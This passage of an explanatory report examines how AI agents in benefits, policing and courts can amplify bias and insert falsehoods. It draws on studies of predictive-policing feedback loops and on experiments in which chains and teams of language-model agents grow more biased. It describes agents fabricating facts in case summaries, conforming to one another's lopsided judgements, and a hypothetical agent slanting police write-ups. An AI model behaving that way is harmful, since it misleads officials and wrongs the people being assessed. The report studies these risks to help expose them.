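# How AI agents amplify bias and spread false information in policing, courts and health care

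## What AI agents do in public decisions, and how bias and falsehood are defined

Public bodies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to search records, draft documents, rank people and process forms. Many of these systems handle one request at a time. An AI agent is a newer kind of system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, files or web forms, with little or no human input between steps. Most current agents are built on a language model, an AI system trained to produce text. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass outputs to one another to produce one result.

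Two faults in AI agents matter a good deal when the state uses them. The agents can treat people differently because of race, sex or age, and they can put false statements into official files. Police forces, courts, benefit offices and hospitals all act on files, so either fault can deprive someone of money, liberty or treatment. The amount of harm depends partly on how much an agent does before a person checks its work.

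### One file, four degrees of autonomy

In an invented case, Mrs Hollis has applied to renew a disability benefit, and her file runs to 140 pages. In a 2021 note on page 31, a caseworker wrote that Mrs Hollis had been working without declaring it. A letter on page 96 withdraws the note because the wages belonged to someone else with the same surname.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, the system retrieves information. A caseworker asks it which parts of the file are relevant to the renewal, and it returns six passages, including one from page 31 but none from page 96. The caseworker still reads the passages, weighs them and makes the decision. She can open the whole file, but she has no particular reason to.

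At the next level up, the system drafts the summary that the caseworker edits and signs. The summary includes the sentence "The claimant has a history of undeclared work," which is based on a single withdrawn note.

A system that recommends also proposes an outcome, such as refusing the renewal or passing the file to fraud investigators, perhaps with a score attached. An official accepts or overrules it. A system that acts will itself stop the payment, send the letter and enter a debt in the accounts. The first official to consider the case may be the one who answers when Mrs Hollis phones.

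The scale measures how far a system goes before a person has to decide something. It doesn't measure the number of steps, since an agent that only retrieves may run forty searches. It also doesn't measure harm, since the error that mattered in the Hollis file occurred at retrieval and everything later depended on it.

### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Governments use language models mostly to find information and draft text. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed its members for *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) and found that 35 of 36 used AI somewhere in government. The most common use of generative AI, reported by 20 countries, was helping officials with tasks such as drafting and search. Fifteen countries used it to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, so they are already dated,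 and they leave out Germany and the United States.

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 list held 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of the official file, classes only 1,040 of them as deployed, with 440 in pilots, 1,479 in development or purchase, 314 retired and about 340 with no stage given. Some of the growth reflects changed reporting, which a NASA spokeswoman gave as the reason her agency's entries rose from 18 to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

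In other respects the list is too short, because it omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It can also omit much of the retrieving and drafting. The White House budget office's (OMB's) *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report first drafts, summaries of long reports and searches of agency information collectively, without including them in the count of individual uses, unless the use is "high-impact".

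Agencies gave that label, which brings extra safeguards, to 445 uses in 2025. The test is whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. The previous administration's test was whether a system controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost the riskier label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to say whether a system is part of the process at all.

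The Hollis file seems to support her point. The search and the summary would probably not meet the principal-basis test, because a caseworker makes the decision, yet the search introduced the error. Federal hiring may be heading the same way. In August 2026, the government's personnel agency said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

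Britain sets a lower threshold. Central government bodies must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that deals directly with citizens or "significantly influences" decisions about people, with narrow exemptions, according to a UK government press release. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 records in April 2026, and by June the *Document type* page for the government's website listed 155. Many algorithmic tools are far simpler than agents. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions' record *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that flags messages from benefit claimants who may be at risk of harm, so that staff see them sooner. The department considered language models for this task but does not currently use them.

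All these totals cover AI of every kind. The closest figures for agents come from a March 2026 survey of more than 200 US government technology executives, which Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reported. The survey's sponsor, ServiceNow, sells software to this market. Fifteen per cent of respondents said their agencies were deploying agents or had already deployed them, and 53% said theirs were exploring agents or planning pilots. For high-risk data such as benefit claims, 78% said a person must formally approve high-risk actions, but not every action. Only 29% had a documented procedure for switching an agent off. Since so few agencies had agents running, many of these answers must describe rules for systems that did not yet exist.

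Staff shortages may make those rules harder to follow. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, said budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He also said agents should have minimal privileges and run unattended only on well-analysed, continuously monitored networks. An adviser at the border agency, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep a human in the loop.

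Detailed accounts of multi-agent systems inside government are rare. *Generative Agents at Work* (Chircu, Sebrak and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Staff there submit requests, some of them 20 pages long, to change the software behind social benefits, and someone has to turn each request into a task for programmers. In the pilot, one agent reads the request and extracts the problem, the system concerned and the change needed. A second breaks this into work items, and a third writes the ticket and files it in the agency's tracking software. A person gives final approval. The system does not decide anyone's benefits, and on the four-degree scale its work is drafting with a small amount of acting.

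Domain experts judged over 80% of the test tickets valid, complete and usable. In 8% of cases the system had to shorten a long request and lost relevant detail. A fourth agent, meant to check each ticket against the original request, was still in development. Error rates also differed between language models. Mistral-Small-24B, which the paper recommends where confidentiality matters, got wrong or left out about 13% of the information it was meant to extract, while the paper's limit for production use is 5%. Llama 4 Maverick, which the agency could also run on its own machines, made no such errors.

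Most AI agents that would act for or on members of the public are still only planned. In September 2026, a working group of officials wrote in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* that AI systems were moving from answering questions to acting with more autonomy. The UK government plans a helper that might one day update a driving licence and register someone with a new doctor after they move house. It would start as a trial in employment and skills, with national rollout possible from late 2027, according to the government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*.

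The American list includes more troubling systems, also still in development. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, point to one that would assess new prison inmates' potential for misconduct and another that would listen to calls on the veterans' crisis line and estimate suicide risk. They add that a typical entry is one sentence long. That is often too little for an outsider to tell whether a system drafts or recommends.

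### Bias, fabrication and misinformation

In this report, bias means a systematic difference in how a process treats or describes people, where the difference follows a trait such as race, sex or age and the purpose of the decision does not justify it. A single bad summary of a claimant's file is a mistake, but summaries are biased if they bring up old suspicions more often for claimants with foreign names.

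Bias amplification means that a process's output is more biased than the data, model or person it started from. Suppose caseworkers' notes mention fraud in 6% of one group's files and 5% of another's, with no good reason for the gap. If the AI summaries mention fraud in 12% and 5% of the files, the gap has grown from one percentage point to seven. If the summaries had kept the gap at one point, they would have passed the bias on without amplifying it.

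A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Misinformation is a broader term for any false information in circulation, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The note on page 31 was misinformation produced by a person. The "history" of undeclared work was a fabrication, and it also becomes misinformation once another office reads the summary and relies on it.

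This report covers bias and falsehood together because both can enter a process as inputs that later steps treat as settled. An official who reads the plain sentence in the Hollis summary can't tell from it whether it rests on sound evidence, a withdrawn note, a fabrication or a search biased against people like Hollis. Each fault can also produce the other. False statements that affect one group more than others are a form of bias, and a biased selection of true statements can give a false impression.

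Bias and falsehood are detected in different ways. Mrs Hollis can disprove the sentence with page 96. But she can't learn from her own file whether claimants of her age or background tend to get worse summaries. To find that out, someone has to compare many files, or run one file twice with a single trait changed. Under an early-2025 version of DWP's AI security policy, staff had to verify that AI output "does not contain any misinformation, or bias". Checking for misinformation is laborious, and checking for bias is close to impossible for someone looking at a single case.

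Staff may also accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Despite the name, it need not involve race, sex or any other trait. An opinion article in Computer Weekly gives the example of a DWP tool that matches sickness-benefit claims to medical profiles. A member of staff reviews each case and decides, but the department's own risk assessment conceded that the review could be less meaningful if staff simply accept the match. Such a tool formally only recommends, but it comes close to acting on its own when a tired reviewer accepts its matches without checking.

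### Counting errors in two groups

Claims about bias are usually claims about counts. Suppose a system flags benefit claims for investigation, and some of the claimants were actually overpaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, flagged | 60 | 150 |
| Overpaid, not flagged | 40 | 50 |
| Correctly paid, flagged | 40 | 100 |
| Correctly paid, not flagged | 860 | 700 |
| All claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

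The selection rate is the share of all claimants whom the system flags, which is 10% in group A (100 of 1,000) and 25% in group B (250 of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share of claimants without overpayments whom the system flags. It is 4.4% in group A (40 of 900) and 12.5% in group B (100 of 800). The false negative rate is the share of overpaid claimants whom the system misses, which is 40% in group A (40 of 100) and 25% in group B (50 of 200). Precision is the share of flagged claimants who were overpaid, and it is 60% in both groups.

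So the agency could truthfully say that its flags are equally reliable for everyone, while a correctly paid person in group B is almost three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. Better engineering would not make the conflict vanish, because the quantities are tied together:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p × (1 − m)

Here r is the share of the group that is overpaid, p is precision and m is the false negative rate. If two groups have different r but the same p, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. Someone has to make a policy choice about which error rate to equalise.

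The difference in selection rates proves little on its own, since group B has twice as many overpaid claimants. But the 10% and 20% figures need checking too, because an office finds overpayments where it looks, and past decisions about where to look may have shaped both numbers. This feedback loop is clearest in predictive policing. The second row of the table is often guesswork because few offices investigate people who haven't been flagged.

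### What is particular to agents

A single prediction can be biased or wrong. An agent adds steps, and small error rates build up across them. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and none are corrected later, 82% of files are still free of errors after ten steps and 67% after twenty. This estimate is pessimistic because agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, but they need access to the original to do so. In the German pilot, the second agent works from what the first one extracted, so a detail lost in extraction stays lost unless a person goes back to the request.

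Agents also make small choices about which information to include and how to present it, which Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues call "micro-decisions" in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. Leaving out page 96 was one of these. No official made that choice or saw it, and the finished summary shows no sign of it.

Whether a trace survives elsewhere depends on the agency. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported August 2026 guidance that requires US agencies to work out which AI material to preserve, with no single rule for all. Almost 90% of the executives in the ServiceNow survey said they required logs of every action, which would help if the logs also showed what the agent read and what it disregarded. Without that information, a person affected by a decision has little basis for challenging it. The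 DRCF, a joint body of British regulators, warned in *The Future of Agentic AI* that agents risk becoming "black boxes" (multi-agent systems presumably more so) and that people may find their decisions difficult to contest.

Speed makes all of this worse because one agent can repeat the same error in a thousand files overnight. Twenty caseworkers have different habits, and a colleague may notice when one of them makes a mistake.

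Standard tests are poorly suited to catching these problems before agents are used in the public sector. Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring a system. They looked for benchmarks with linked, realistic tasks from public-sector work and scores that covered cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met every criterion.

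## Predictive policing: how a skewed record feeds itself

Predictive policing uses crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In the place-based kind, software divides a city into small squares, estimates the crime rate in each for the coming shift and marks the highest-scoring squares for extra patrols. Officers record what they find there, and the new records are used in later forecasts. Each round of decisions therefore shapes the data for the next, and this feedback loop can preserve or enlarge a skew in the record.

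The best-known studies date from 2016 to 2018 and concern software much simpler than an AI agent. The software recommended places to patrol, and officers decided whether to go, whom to stop and what to write down.

### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and police record ten incidents for each full day they patrol in either district. The past record happens to hold 60 incidents from North and 40 from South. The record after ten more days depends on how the police use it to assign patrols.

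| Rule for sending patrols | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Patrols split in proportion to the record | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Patrols split evenly | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Sending everyone to the leading district amplifies the bias, and after a hundred days North would account for 96% of the record. A proportional split preserves the bias indefinitely without increasing it, because North keeps supplying 60% of the new incidents and the data seem to confirm the forecast every day. An even split would slowly correct the record, but that means ignoring the forecast altogether.

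Real systems have been closer to the winner-takes-all rule. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) reports that by 2015 almost sixty US cities used software from PredPol, one of the first companies in the field. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, PredPol marked the 24 highest-scoring squares per district and shift, so the square ranked 25th was not marked. The effect on patrols was milder than in the table, because officers visited the squares between calls and PredPol suggested spending only about six minutes an hour there.

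### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, worked out what PredPol's published algorithm would have done with drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm comes from earthquake research, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. For each square it computes

predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωd)

Here μ is the square's usual rate, d is the number of days since a past incident there, and the sum runs over the incidents in the training period. Each incident adds some risk, set by θ, which fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for race, income or how often the police were in the square.

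To check the police record against an independent measure of drug crime, Lum and Isaac built a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square. Estimated use followed population density and was otherwise fairly even. Drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

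They then ran the algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. The simulation did not yet include a feedback loop, because the patrols were hypothetical and added nothing to the data.

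To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes observed in each flagged square by 20% and fed the extra crimes into the following days' forecasts. The algorithm's predictions for flagged squares moved further and further from those for the rest. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what follows if officers find more crime where they are sent, but does not measure how much more they actually find. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for an actual police force.

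PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a fair reason not to read the Oakland figures as a description of PredPol's customers. HRDAG, the human rights data group where the study originated, answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime is one of the few offences that can be measured independently of police records. The data also included incidents that never led to an arrest. The feedback loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, since the extra crime police find in flagged squares would distort even a record that started out accurate.

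### The urn model

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how such a loop behaves in a simplified case. In their model, an urn might start with 60 red balls, one for each recorded incident in North, and 40 black balls, one for each in South. Each morning someone draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour decides where the only patrol officer goes that day. Another ball of that colour is added only if the officer finds a crime. The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of North's share of crime.

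When crime is equal in the two districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40, which has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The true share, 50%, is at the edge of the likely range. If the record had started at 6 and 4, the average would be the same but the spread would be three times as wide, so early luck matters most where records are short.

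The runaway in the paper's title occurs when crime rates differ. Say a visit to North turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to South 11%. In the long run, the urn fills with black balls and the officer goes to South practically every day, though South has only 52% of the crime. This happens because each black ball brings in new balls slightly faster than each red one does, and the difference compounds, like savings at a slightly higher interest rate.

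A proportional split is safe only if crime is exactly equal in South and North, but its failure may take a long time to show. Under the split in the table, if a full patrol found 11 incidents a day in South and 10 in North, South's share of the record would take nearly two years to climb from 40% to 50%. Until then, the loop would look like a correction.

Calls from residents restrain the loop, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. If residents' reports and officers' finds count equally and both reflect true crime, North's long-run share x satisfies

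x = a(1 + x) / [a(1 + x) + b(2 − x)]

where a and b are the crime rates in North and South. Ensign and colleagues tried the model on the two Oakland areas with the most drug incidents on record, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. The busier area should get 56.7% of the patrols. With officers' finds alone, the simulated urn sent it 100%. With residents' reports included, the formula gives about 60%. Accurate reports from the public would therefore remove most of the error in this case.

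They correct for this by discarding some of the incidents officers find, and more of them where there are more officers. If North gets 60% of the patrols in the equal-crime example, officers find six incidents a day there and four in South. Discarding 60% of North's incidents and 40% of South's leaves 2.4 from each, so North's share of the record moves towards the true 50%. Residents' reports don't need this filtering. The method treats PredPol's algorithm as a black box and filters only its input. In 300 simulated years, patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the filter. With it, they stayed around the correct ratio, though they were still very noisy.

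To apply the correction, a police force would have to know where its patrols went and which incidents the patrols discovered. The proof also assumes that officers discover crimes, and residents report them, at the true rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction might fail without that assumption.

### Victims' reports are uneven too

Most place-based systems relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. Much of the data therefore doesn't depend on officers' discretion, but it still depends on whether victims choose to report. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites US survey figures showing that victims reported 63% of robberies to the police, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

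Differences in reporting between neighbourhoods can skew a predictive map. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, where the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. They simulated six years of crime based on the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 squares in the city with the most predicted crime. Usaquén, the district with the lowest reporting rate and the highest share of victims, got only 20% of the hot spots it should have, while Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it.

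The simulation had no feedback, so the skew came entirely from the data. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the truth, but they were often in the wrong squares because reporting rates also vary within a district.

This bias does not always run against the same people. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, 44%. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas, to find places where the record looks odd. An odd pattern is a reason to investigate but, as the paper states, it does not measure how much crime is missing from the record.

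### What happened when police used the forecasts

Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three Los Angeles divisions received a daily map with twenty target boxes, each 500 feet square. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes. Each day's map was selected at random, and the officers weren't told which kind they had.

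Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but relative to the amount of crime there, they were about level in two divisions and lower in the third.

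This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more skewed than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether arrests were biased under both methods, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The analysts and the algorithm could each draw on records from the other's days, so a growing skew would have affected both maps. The Markup describes the study as research by PredPol's own founders, which is a reason to want studies by other researchers.

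Jabri provides one, from an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol forecast, which moved the boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes, but nobody sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that police had been told to patrol with similar ones that they hadn't.

Patrolled boxes had about three fewer serious crimes per thousand boxes. But the gap in arrests between Black and white people widened for serious violent crime, because arrests of white people fell. It also widened for traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion and arrests of Black people appear to have risen. These results don't contradict the Los Angeles trial, because Jabri compared extra patrols with none, while the trial compared two ways of choosing where to send patrols.

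Whether the feedback loop grows or weakens depends partly on which crimes the forecast includes. If a patrol deters burglars, the burglary count falls and the square is less likely to come up again. But the patrol may also stop more drivers and raise the traffic count, and a forecast that included traffic offences would then send it back.

Hot-spot mapping, the older alternative, shows where recorded crime is densest, and it has a feedback loop too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares it with PredPol's method by replaying 300 days of real Baltimore crime under each. The study used eight set-ups, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. PredPol's method detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight and had the smallest racial gap in patrol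 share in five. Yet patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight set-ups under PredPol's method, compared with six under hot-spot maps based on the last month's crime.

When PredPol's method used only aggravated assaults, patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, they drifted towards white ones in most set-ups. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as if it held every crime and gave all neighbourhoods the same reporting rate, so patrols in the real Baltimore may not drift the same way. The results still show why a finding from Oakland can't replace a test on a city's own records.

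### The loop that runs through people

The forecasts change where officers go, and they may also change what officers think they see. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this kind of influence on ordinary volunteers doing a task unrelated to police work.

Fifty people looked at groups of twelve faces for half a second and said whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but they answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers, and it labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time. Another fifty people then did the task alongside the model, giving their own answer on each trial before they saw the model's. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time beforehand, but averaged 56% over the sessions with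 the model and reached 61% in the last one.

The model enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards sad, it reproduced the three-point tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the labels, a model will be right most often by always giving the more common answer. Police records of vague categories such as suspicious behaviour could well be noisy in this way, though the study did not test any.

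In a parallel chain of only people, the bias did not grow. Volunteers changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. The model's label explained part of this difference, since people who believed the model was a human absorbed less of its bias. In a separate task, people estimated how many moving dots went to the right. A biased algorithm swayed them about as much as an accurate one did, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Working with the accurate algorithm improved their estimates.

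The main experiment covered only one turn of the loop, because nobody retrained the model on the last group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts. Still, the result raises a problem for human review, because an officer who has worked with a skewed forecast for a year may no longer be able to check it independently.

### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026, and what an agent would change

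Recent systems draw on more kinds of data and work faster. Dubai's police use AI maps to follow emergencies and direct patrols in real time, according to *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali, 2026). In October 2026 Motorola Solutions launched a platform that uses its AI assistant for analytics and reporting in public safety agencies, according to *How Motorola Solutions’ New “Insights” Platform Helps Public Safety Agencies Identify Trends* (Police Magazine, 2026), a company press release that contains no test of bias.

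Other forecasts single out people. A September 2026 Techdirt post tagged *predictive policing* describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who act on the system's recommendations by pulling over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. A successful search would count in the method's favour. But drivers the system never picked would go unchecked, as unflagged benefit claims do, so there would be no hit rate for them to compare with the system's.

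In all these loops, someone other than the forecasting software writes the record. An agent that both allocated patrols and wrote up what they found would remove that separation. AI tools already draft police reports, and agents that exchange text can amplify a bias without any new data. None of the studies above tested an agent that did both police jobs, but the two-district example suggests that such an agent could reinforce a skewed record.

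Suppose the agent splits patrols evenly, and officers come across five incidents a day in each district. Because North looks rougher in the past records, the agent writes up one extra borderline event there each day as a crime. North then gains six records a day to South's five, and its share of the record levels off at about 55% instead of falling to 50%. The correction from the urn model can't remove this error, because it adjusts only for differences in patrols, and here both districts get the same number. If the agent split patrols in proportion to the record, the extra write-ups would have the same effect as a higher crime rate, and North would eventually get nearly all the patrols.

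An agent could also make the loop easier to break. Ensign and colleagues' filter requires data on whether each incident came from a resident's call or a patrol, and on how much patrol time each district received. Software that dispatches patrols and files reports could store both facts with every record at almost no cost, if someone required it to.

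## Experiments on bias in teams of AI agents

People who work alongside a biased model can absorb some of its bias, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces showed. AI agents may also absorb bias from one another. In a multi-agent system, one agent often reads another's answer before giving its own, so it can turn a slight preference in the first answer into an argument in its own. Developers usually hope the agents will instead catch one another's errors.

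Several research groups have tested teams of AI agents for bias, with conflicting results. Some teams became more biased than their members, and others less. All the tests used written scenarios, existing data sets or simulated games rather than live public systems, so they can show how bias grows between agents but not how often this happens in a benefits office or a court.

### Four agents in a row

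In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) tested eight language models on 70 scenarios. Each scenario describes three people in the same situation, such as applicants for a work visa or patients waiting for a kidney, who differ in age, gender and race. Four agents running on the same model consider the scenario in turn. The first divides a probability of 1 among the three people according to who should have priority, and gives a reason. Each later agent reads the scenario and all the earlier reasoning, then makes its own division.

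To measure how lopsided each division was, Li and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For three people, their formula reduces to

G = highest probability − lowest probability

An even split scores 0, and giving everything to one person scores 1. In the paper's example, one agent answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the next answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The scores in the paper are 0.267 and 0.400 because the calculation in the appendix divides by 3 where the formula divides by 2. The second score is 1.5 times the first either way, so the error doesn't affect comparisons between agents.

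With seven of the eight models, the fourth agent's average score was higher than the first agent's. The rise ranged from 22% for Step-1 to 65% for GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score fell by 20%.

Giving the agents different jobs did little to stop the rise in bias. In a chain of a doctor, an engineer, a lawyer and a merchant, the bias score also ended higher than it began with seven of the eight models. In another chain, the third agent evaluated the earlier analyses and lowered the score with six models, but the fourth agent, which wrote the summary, raised it again with all eight.

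Mixing models only partly helped. In a denser network that the agents went through four times, the score rose to 2.04 times its starting value when every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times when every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two. These ratios don't show where each model began. In the simple chain, DeepSeek-R1 went from 0.27 to 0.38 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.10 to 0.16, so DeepSeek-R1 was more lopsided throughout even though its bias grew proportionally less.

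Li and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to a visa scenario with applicants aged 40, 60 and 90: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Without it, a Gemini model gave the applicants 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively. (The paper's figure and appendix name different versions of Gemini.) With it, the first agent gave the 40-year-old 0.6, and the other three agents gave him 0.7. Most of the shift therefore happened before any agent had read another's answer.

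Li and colleagues describe the sentence as neutral, although it generalises about age. The prompt also told the agents to consider "age, race, gender", and the agents cited that instruction in their reasons while noting that real visa decisions may not discriminate on those grounds. Most public bodies would want agents to be told to disregard these characteristics.

Other features of the test make it a poor measure of how much these models discriminate. Asking the agents who should come first pushes them to choose between people whose cases are nearly the same. The visa agent described 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 as the most even split it could manage, so an attempt at neutrality still received a bias score of 0.1. Some preferences may also be justified. One chain came to favour a 50-year-old for a kidney over patients aged 80 and 90, on the grounds that he would benefit for longer, and the score counts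 this as bias too.

Most of the models date from 2024. The DeepSeek-V3 chain's final choices favoured younger, female and Black candidates, so amplification does not always disadvantage the groups that discrimination has usually harmed. The finding that bias grew along the chain is better supported, since every agent in it had the same scenario and much the same instructions.

### Teams of three different models

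In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) used a less artificial test, with questions that had right answers. They built 20 teams, each with three different language models. Twelve teams predicted whether 488 people in an American data set earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted which of 763 German bank customers were bad credit risks. The agents discussed each case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. In one format they read one another's answers from the start, and in the other each wrote a draft before seeing the others' answers.

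Madigan and colleagues then compared how accurate the predictions were for men and for women. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points for three of the income teams.

| Team | Each member alone | Open discussion | Separate drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
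| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 is in all three teams, but its own gap doesn't predict theirs. One team was worse than any of its members, one was better than all of them, and one did about as well as its best member. But with 488 people, a change of two points can result from a handful of predictions, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

Across all the teams, the median accuracy gap was 3% smaller than the members' own gaps on the income data and 8% smaller on the credit data. But at the 99th percentile, the gap was about 130% larger on both datasets.

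The median gap falls slightly when agents confer, but each agency runs one particular team, and everybody it assesses is exposed to that team's bias. Suppose ten agencies each start with a gap of 10 points. Nine introduce teams that cut it to 9.7, and the tenth introduces one that raises it to 23. The median improves but the average rises to 11, and the people assessed by the tenth agency face more than twice the gap they did before. That agency could only have found this out by testing the whole team.

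Madigan and colleagues also report increases of up to tenfold in the gap in precision, not accuracy. The size of these increases depends heavily on which model the team is compared with. On the income data, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 2.3 points, while its team had a gap of 25.6 points in open discussion, more than ten times as large. But GPT-4.1, a member of the same team, already had a gap of 15.3 points alone, and the team's gap was less than twice that. With only 20 teams, the largest increases also come from a few comparisons, so although they are a good reason to test every team, they don't reliably show how often a team will go badly wrong.

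### How agents pull one another along

One of Li and colleagues' transcripts shows how a preference can grow without any new evidence. A website is considering whether to suspend the accounts of three writers, aged 50, 80 and 100. The first agent gives the 100-year-old a probability of 0.5, the second 0.6, and the third and fourth 0.7. No new fact about her comes up, and the third agent's reason repeats most of the second's wording. (The scenario leaves unclear whether "priority" would mean keeping the account or losing it.)

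This is conformity, the tendency of an agent to move towards the answers it has read. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, worked out what conformity does to a group by borrowing a model that physicists use for magnets. In simplified form, it is

m′ = tanh(km + b)

Here m is the group's average position in one round, from −1 if every agent picks option A to +1 if every agent picks option B, and m′ is its average position in the next round. The agents' own preference for B is b, and k is the strength of the other agents' influence, which grows with each agent's tendency to conform and with the number of other agents it can see. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, shrinks both k and b. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

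Suppose b is 0.05, so an agent working alone picks B 52.5% of the time. The table shows the share of agents that pick B once a large group has settled.

| Pull of the others (k) | Share picking B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 94% |

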